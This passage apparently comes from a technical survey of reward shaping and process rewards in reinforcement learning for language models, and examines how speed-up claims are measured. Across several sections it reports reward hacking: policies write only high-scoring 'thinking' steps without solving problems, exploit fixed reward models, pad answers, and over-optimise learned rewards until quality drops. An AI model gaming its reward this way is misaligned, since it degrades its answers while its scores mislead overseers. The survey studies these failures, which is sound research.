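where the average is over the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. With β = 0.05, as in Cui and colleagues' experiments, the best endings dominate. If half the endings would score 1 and half −1, the running total is about 0.97. A token therefore loses much credit only if it makes good endings very unlikely. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of reward, reports that adding step labels brought no further improvement.

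*AgentRM* (2025) writes the same reward as a difference between successive values, so the rewards telescope and the value is a potential. Updating the potential between batches is safe under the theorem for dynamic potentials, since the checker stays the same. However, the guarantee fails because the potential at the end of the response is the model's log-odds rather than zero. As a result, of two correct solutions, the one the model is more confident about gets the higher reward.

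PRIME's baseline also makes the reward depend on length. It subtracts from each token's reward the average token reward in the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose that average is 0.01, there is no discounting, and two responses each have a total reward of 2. After the subtraction, a 100-token response has a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and a 300-token response has a total of 2 − 3 = −1. An ordinary baseline could not have this effect, because it would not depend on the length of the rest of the response.

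Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on example solutions, then sampled four responses to each of 256 prompts per training step. The comparison run took its reward from the checker alone and used the same kind of baseline. PRIME reached that run's final training reward with 2.5 times fewer samples, and its own final reward was 6.9% higher. After 240 steps, or about 246,000 responses before filtering, PRIME's average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 41.0%, compared with 36.9% for the checker-only run.

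The speed-up is less clear on the benchmarks. PRIME scored 36.8% at step 80, almost as high as the comparison run at step 240, but fell to 36.5% at step 160. It was three times as fast if 36.8% counts as a match, and less than 1.5 times as fast otherwise. Counting samples also leaves out the computation needed to run and update a second model with 7 billion parameters.

Continuous updating appears to help. A process reward model that started as a copy of the fine-tuned policy and learned during training did better than one that Cui and colleagues had trained beforehand on extra responses. However, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that rewards of this form may generalise worse than those from a separate output layer, possibly because they rely more on superficial features of individual tokens.

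### Counting only the weakest step

*Stop Summation* (2025) keeps an ordinary process reward model and replaces the sum of its scores with the minimum. The method, called PURE, reweights the scores so that the return from step $t$ becomes

$$G_t = \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_n)$$

for steps up to the weakest one. Extra steps cannot raise a minimum, so five steps at 0.9 now beat ten at 0.8. The return also stays within the range of a single score, which makes it easier for a critic to predict. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains the argument against summation in terms of errors. If a process reward model overrates one kind of step, a sum pays the policy again every time it repeats that step.

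*Stop Summation* gives an example in which a policy trained on the sum of its step rewards learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. In the same example, training on the minimum step reward lowered the probability of every step in a faulty solution, with the largest drop at the first mistake.

The minimum step score isn't a sum of potential differences, so the 1999 theorem doesn't apply. A correct solution with one step at 0.3 would get less reward than a wrong one whose steps all score 0.6. PURE can prevent this by adding the checker's verdict to the reward. If the verdict is worth 1 and step scores lie between 0 and 1, a correct solution never gets less than a wrong one. But a policy that cannot solve every problem may still get more reward by giving up accuracy for higher step scores. A policy that is right 80% of the time with an average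 minimum of 0.9 gets 1.7, while one that is right 90% of the time with an average minimum of 0.5 gets 1.4.

### DeepSeek's objections and later comparisons

Cui and colleagues list three obstacles to using process rewards on a large scale. First, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether a given step is correct. Second, the model being trained can exploit a fixed process reward model, and keeping the reward model up to date requires a constant supply of new labels. Third, training a separate reward model adds cost. They write that DeepSeek reached similar conclusions in its 2025 report on R1, a model trained mainly with rewards for verifiable outcomes.

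The four studies support most of this. Gao and colleagues' policy exploited a fixed model within one epoch, and the example in *Stop Summation* shows a similar failure. Setlur and colleagues' fixed verifier kept working, but it needed millions of completions. PRIME answers the objections most directly because it needs no definition of a step and no labels beyond the checker's. Its gain of about four points over the checker alone is evidence that step-level rewards can help, but it does not show that they are worth the extra resources in much larger training runs.

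The 2026 experiments on P2T, described in the previous section, also found a gain from scoring intermediate steps. Giving every token its step's score raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over training on the outcome alone, even without P2T's finer division of the scores. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced P2T, and each of the earlier gains was also reported by the team that proposed the method.

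Practice has changed less. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* attributes recent progress in mathematical and code reasoning largely to outcome rewards that a program can verify. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all current methods assign credit using full returns, which cancel correct potential-based shaping on average, so a step reward that speeds up such methods usually does so by changing what they optimise. In mathematics, checking answers with a program can show whether that change has done harm. RLHF has no such check, and a policy that pads its answers to score higher on a process reward model might also score higher on the outcome reward model.

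## How speed-up claims are tested

PRIME's speed-up over training with the checker alone ranges from less than 1.5 times to 3 times, depending on the measure and on what counts as a match. Other speed-ups depend on the same choices and on which resources researchers count.

### Thresholds and averages

Suppose a method's performance after spending compute $c$ is

$$y = \frac{A}{1 + M/c},$$

where $A$ is the ceiling it approaches and $M$ is the compute that takes it halfway there. Method 1 has $A$ = 0.60 and $M$ = 1,000, and method 2 has $A$ = 0.65 and $M$ = 2,000. At $c$ = 1,000, method 1 leads by 0.30 to 0.22. At 40,000, it trails by 0.585 to 0.619.

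Researchers most often report the number of steps or samples a method needs to reach a threshold. Solving the formula for $c$ gives very different values for different thresholds.

| Threshold | Compute for method 1 | Compute for method 2 | Speed of method 1 relative to method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 1,714 | 1.7 times as fast |
| 0.50 | 5,000 | 6,667 | 1.3 times as fast |
| 0.55 | 11,000 | 11,000 | Equal |
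| 0.59 | 59,000 | 19,667 | A third as fast |
| 0.62 | Never | 41,333 | Never gets there |

A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the curves can report any of these rows. A natural threshold is the baseline's best score, which *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses to claim that Attention Based Credit (ABC) needed fewer than half the steps. With this threshold, the speed-up depends on how long the baseline ran. If method 1 is the baseline and stops at 20,000, method 2 reaches method 1's best score 1.4 times as fast. Running method 1 to 59,000 raises its score by less than 0.02 but makes method 2 look 3 times as fast.

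The average reward during training can be compared without choosing a threshold, but it combines early learning speed and final performance in one number. At $c$ = 20,000, method 2 has a higher reward than method 1 (0.591 compared with 0.571), but its average so far is lower (0.494 compared with 0.509).

Averaging over repeat runs can also make a difference in reliability look like a difference in speed. Suppose eight of ten baseline runs reach a reward of 8 by step 1,000 and the other two collapse to 0. The average is 6.4 and never reaches 8. If all ten shaped runs reach 8 by step 1,000, comparing the averages would suggest an unlimited speed-up, even though the successful baseline runs were just as fast. Chan and colleagues' ordinary baseline showed a similar pattern when they made film reviews longer.

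### What a step costs

Comparing methods by steps or samples is fair only if their batch sizes and response lengths are similar. One step may use 64 responses and another 1,024, and one response may be ten times as long as another.

Wall-clock time covers everything that happens during a run, but it depends on the equipment and how well the program uses it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared two ways of organising the same training. In one, the GPUs that generate responses and the GPUs that update the policy work in alternating phases. In the other, both groups work continuously and exchange responses and new weights as soon as these are ready. The second was much more efficient, largely because the GPUs spent less time idle. A slow reward calculation might add no time on a system with idle GPUs but delay every step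 on another.

Total compute is the fairest basis for comparing runs if it includes scoring and preparation. Suppose an ordinary run takes 10,000 steps at 1 GPU-hour each. A shaped run takes 5,000 steps, but scoring unfinished text raises the compute per step to 1.6 GPU-hours, and training the scoring model takes another 3,000 GPU-hours. The shaped run is twice as fast in steps but uses 11,000 GPU-hours in total. If developers use the scoring model for three runs, the average falls to 9,000 GPU-hours per run, a speed-up of 1.1.

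The total work counted in a speed-up claim should include scoring, which has mattered in practice for SCAR, and preparation, which has mattered for the verifier of Setlur and colleagues. It should also include trial runs to tune the method, although papers rarely report them.

### Rate and ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted curves like those of the two methods to real training runs on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers. They model the pass rate after compute $C$ as

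$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting level, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. The earlier example has $R_0 = 0$ and $B = 1$.

Khatri and colleagues treat a higher $B$, which means a steeper curve, as greater efficiency, but this is true only after the midpoint. They report $B$ = 2.01 for their recommended recipe and 1.77 for a version with an older loss function. If both had the same midpoint, the recommended recipe would take 14% less compute than the other version to reach 90% of its total gain, but 16% more to reach the first 10%.

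The main experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 problems from a set of about 53,000 and sampled 16 answers to each every 100 steps. They generally ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and does not follow the curve, and fitted $A$, $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ to the rest. After testing individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, they combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, fitting each curve to the first half of the run and checking it against the second. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

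Some of the results show how misleading a short comparison can be. Raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but moved the midpoint, where half the total gain has been made, from 2,542 GPU-hours to 10,909. At 2,542 GPU-hours, the fitted curve for the larger batch has made only 8% of its total gain, so a comparison that ended there would have favored the smaller batch despite its lower ceiling.

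Whether a change affects the rate or the ceiling can also depend on the rest of the recipe. Computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from ScaleRL made little difference, and every ScaleRL variant that reversed a single choice had a ceiling within the margin of error. A shaping method that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe might add nothing to a strong one.

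Khatri and colleagues set this margin of error at 0.02 based on three runs of ScaleRL, whose fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way. The gap of 0.05 between methods 1 and 2 would count as real by this standard, but three runs of one recipe are weak evidence of how much results vary between runs of other recipes.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, they got a ceiling of a perfect 1.0. With their own formula they got 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets. It compares the formula with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the training runs with an average $R^2$ above 0.99, although the straight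 line has no ceiling. Predictions were reliable up to twice the fitted compute for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning. A good fit to a short run is therefore weak evidence of where the ceiling lies.

Correct potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, so it should change how fast an agent learns but not the best performance it can reach. For this reason, Chan and colleagues expected ABC to have little effect on final performance, and they attribute any lasting gain to a better local optimum. If a shaped run levels off higher than the baseline, the likely explanations are that the baseline got stuck before reaching the best policy it could represent or that the added reward changed the goal. A longer or better-tuned baseline run might close the gap if the baseline was stuck, but not if the goal changed.

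These curves can only rise, which limits their use in RLHF. When a policy over-optimises a reward model, true quality peaks and then falls, so there is no ceiling to estimate. It would be more useful to compare how high each method peaks and how much compute it needs to get there. Unstable training causes a similar problem. One GRPO-based recipe that Khatri and colleagues tested broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its early progress could not have predicted this.

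### Reward, KL distance and an independent judge

The learned reward may rise faster only because the policy is moving away from the reference model faster, as might happen if the learning rate were doubled. Plotting reward against KL distance from the reference model helps to distinguish this from a real improvement, because two runs that follow the same path at different speeds produce the same curve.

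The KL distance also shows when a policy has moved further from the reference model than its reward required. Suppose the reference model considers four responses equally likely, and two score 1 and two score 0. One policy writes each good response 45% of the time and each bad one 5% of the time. A second writes one good response 90% of the time and one bad response 10% of the time. Both have an average reward of 0.9, but their KL distances are 0.37 and 1.06. The second policy no longer writes one of the good responses, and its reward is no higher. For a given reward model and reference model, each KL distance has a maximum average reward, which the first policy achieves at its distance. Potential-based shaping cannot raise that maximum, but it can help a policy get closer to it.

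SCAR, like ABC, achieved more reward than the ordinary baseline at similar KL distances from the reference model. Chan and colleagues also found that their baseline first moved too far from the reference model and then came partly back. Ending training at a fixed KL distance could therefore have stopped the baseline too early and made ABC look better than it was.

A plot of reward against training time can show a speed-up while the answers get worse, because the reward comes from the same model that the policy is learning to exploit. Fu and colleagues used the reward model to estimate how often the policy would beat its starting point, then compared that estimate with the win rate given by a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3. For methods that rescaled the reward, the two agreed at first, but the win rate dropped suddenly once the estimate passed about 0.8. A method that reached an estimate of 0.95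 in half the time would therefore have produced worse answers sooner. For methods that changed the reward model itself, the estimate and the win rate did not match at any level.

Automated judges have biases, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. To counter this, Fu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair in both orders, while Cao and colleagues randomised the order. Win rates are also uncertain because test sets are limited. Fu and colleagues used 256 test examples, so a measured win rate of 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 comparisons, SCAR's 54.9% win rate over ABC in dialogue has a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 58%. These error estimates account only for the choice of prompts, and a second training run could shift the result further.

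### Tuned baselines and repeat runs

A baseline can lose because its settings suit it poorly. Chan et al. and Cao et al. used the same PPO settings for every method on a given task. This prevents a new method from benefiting from better settings that the paper doesn't mention, but the shared settings may still suit one method better than another. For example, spreading a reward over many tokens changes the size of the early updates, so the best learning rate may change too.

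Fu and colleagues tuned their settings so that the learned reward would keep growing. That seems a poor criterion for a study of over-optimisation, since such settings may also make answers deteriorate sooner. The untransformed baseline might have collapsed less severely if they had tuned it for win rate.

The new method and the baseline should also get the same amount of tuning. If 20 settings are equally good and the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above average by luck. A researcher who tries 20 settings for the new method and one for the baseline can therefore expect to measure a gain of nearly 2 points even if the method does nothing.

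Khatri and colleagues found that tuning can change a baseline's ceiling as well as its speed. In DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the ceiling rose and then fell as they raised the limit on increases in a token's probability. When they compared DAPO with their own recipe, they gave DAPO a larger batch. It still had more usable responses per step after they discarded prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong, so any bias from batch size would have favoured DAPO.

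Small benchmarks add further noise. AIME 2024, a popular mathematics test for language models, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points. If a model has an even chance of solving each problem and attempts each once, the standard error of its score is about 9 points. Repeated attempts reduce this error but don't make the 30 problems more representative of mathematics. Hochlehnert and colleagues devoted *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) to the field's widespread reproducibility problems.

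A larger test set held out from the training problems gives less noisy results, but it only measures performance on similar problems. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with smaller batches, accuracy on the 1,000 held-out problems kept improving after progress on outside benchmarks had stalled. A speed-up measured on the held-out problems would not have carried over to those benchmarks.

### Rewards without information

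If a shaped reward works by identifying which tokens or steps were good, it should beat a reward of the same form without that information. One control gives every token an equal share of the score, so the reward still arrives earlier but doesn't distinguish good tokens from bad ones. In the 2024 dialogue experiment, this control achieved most of ABC's gain.

Chan and colleagues also tried dividing the score according to the policy's own attention weights instead of the reward model's. On film reviews, two versions of this did slightly better than equal shares and about as well as the ordinary single score, with much overlap between runs. The extra gain from ABC therefore seems to depend on what the reward model attends to, not just on uneven shares. A stricter test would shuffle ABC's shares among the tokens of each response, changing their positions but not their sizes.

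A random reward carries no information about quality. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with such rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, reports that accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and by 29.1 with correct ones, so random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain. Accuracy improved little or fell on two other model families, Llama and OLMo2. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025.

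Random rewards can have a consistent effect, even though their positive and negative updates would cancel on average under a simple policy gradient. One explanation is that clipping in PPO and GRPO prevents this cancellation. Suppose the limit is a 20% relative change in a token's probability. Once the probability rises past that limit, clipping blocks further rewards for the token but still allows penalties. Once it falls by more than 20%, clipping blocks further penalties but still allows rewards. A token that starts at 10% can cross either limit. One that starts at 90% can cross only the lower limit, because a 20% rise would take it to 108%. If it does, the remaining updates tend to raise its probability again. Likely tokens therefore become more likely. If the model already tends to reason in a way that works, such as writing code, random rewards can strengthen that tendency.

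Other researchers dispute how much this explains. Some suspect contamination, meaning that the model saw the benchmark before reinforcement learning began. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and validation problems in the MATH dataset are so similar. Others argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that random rewards also help strong models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as unresolved, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

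*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives evidence that the starting model and the prompt both matter. The researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Their explanation is that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. In a separate comparison, two models trained on identical responses with random rewards changed by different amounts.

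These results concern rewards for correct answers, but they apply to tests of shaping too. A large gain over the starting model is poor evidence that a reward is informative, especially on a benchmark older than the model. A better test of a process reward would add random step scores, with the same average and spread as the real ones, to the checker's verdict. If the random scores speed up training almost as much as the real ones, the information in the scores matters little. This is plausible, since *ReDit* reported that adding random noise to rewards made training converge faster.

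The choice of model also affects tests for harm. *Checking the Checkers* describes findings that a policy too weak to produce the response that triggers a reward error cannot exploit that error, and that Llama 3.1 8B resisted exploiting rewards that Qwen models of similar size exploited. A shaped reward that seems safe with one small model may therefore fail with a stronger model or one from another family.

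### The shaping studies compared

The table compares four studies of RLHF on these points.

| Study | Policy size | Repeat runs | Main measures | Controls | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, Chan and colleagues | GPT-2, 6 billion and 7 billion | Ten on film reviews | Average learned reward; steps to the baseline's best | Equal shares; the policy's attention; KL distance | AlpacaEval 2.0, on dialogue against the ordinary baseline |
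| SCAR, Cao and colleagues | GPT-2, 1 billion and 7 billion | Five; one for GPU time | Final learned reward; reward per GPU-hour | Equal shares; ABC; KL distance on film reviews | Gemini 2.5 Pro on summaries, GPT-4 Turbo on dialogue |
| PAR, Fu and colleagues | 2 billion and 8 billion | Not stated | Win rate after one epoch and at the best checkpoint | Seven other methods; stronger KL penalty; simple cap | DeepSeek-V3 |
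| MeRLa, Chu | 8 billion | Three | Steps to 90% of each method's own final reward | PPO and DAPO, without plain GRPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 |

The evidence that shaping speeds up learning comes almost entirely from learned rewards. Judges compared only finished policies, so their verdicts don't show how many steps each method needed to reach a given quality of answer. Fu and colleagues tracked the win rate throughout training, but they were testing whether it would decline. To measure whether shaping improves answer quality faster, researchers would have to judge checkpoints from every method at regular intervals and repeat this over several training runs.

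SCAR has the most complete set of comparisons, but the variation it reports for dialogue would be unusually small for five separate training runs. The ± figures for all four methods are 0.00 or 0.01 over five seeds, while the ordinary baseline's figure on film reviews is 0.86. If the seeds changed only the sampling of test responses, the figures would not show how much results vary between training runs.

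In studies of process rewards, a program can check the final answers, so the studies don't need a language model as a judge. A run that uses only the checker is an obvious baseline.

### Evidence at large scale

All four studies in the table are small compared with the runs that determine a ceiling. Chan and colleagues trained on a single GPU and describe their dialogue experiment as a proof of concept. Cao and colleagues also used one GPU per experiment, and the version of SCAR that needed the most compute took 48 GPU-hours for 1,000 training steps on summarisation. One run by Khatri and colleagues took 16,000 GPU-hours, more than 300 times as many, on newer hardware. DeepSeek spent about 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without first fine-tuning on example answers.

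The only reward shaping in Khatri and colleagues' large comparison is a length penalty. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. Correct responses of up to 12,000 tokens kept their full reward, and the penalty then rose steadily to 1 at 14,000 tokens, so even the longest correct answer scored above a wrong one. The penalty replaced ScaleRL's usual method, which interrupts the model and tells it to answer, and brought no improvement over 16,000 GPU-hours of training. Since both versions controlled length, the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty is better than no length control. It also has little bearing on potential-based shaping, because the penalty deliberately makes long answers less valuable.

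Khatri and colleagues leave dense rewards to future work and name the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues as an example. They also found little help in what laboratories had published by October 2025. OpenAI had released no details of how it trained o1. The reports on Magistral, Kimi k1.5 and MiniMax-01 described training recipes but included no extensive experiments showing that their choices beat the alternatives.

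A large laboratory could test one dense reward by the same method, though the test would need a lot of compute. Three runs with the reward and three without, at 16,000 GPU-hours each, would take 96,000 GPU-hours, slightly less than Khatri and colleagues' longest single run.
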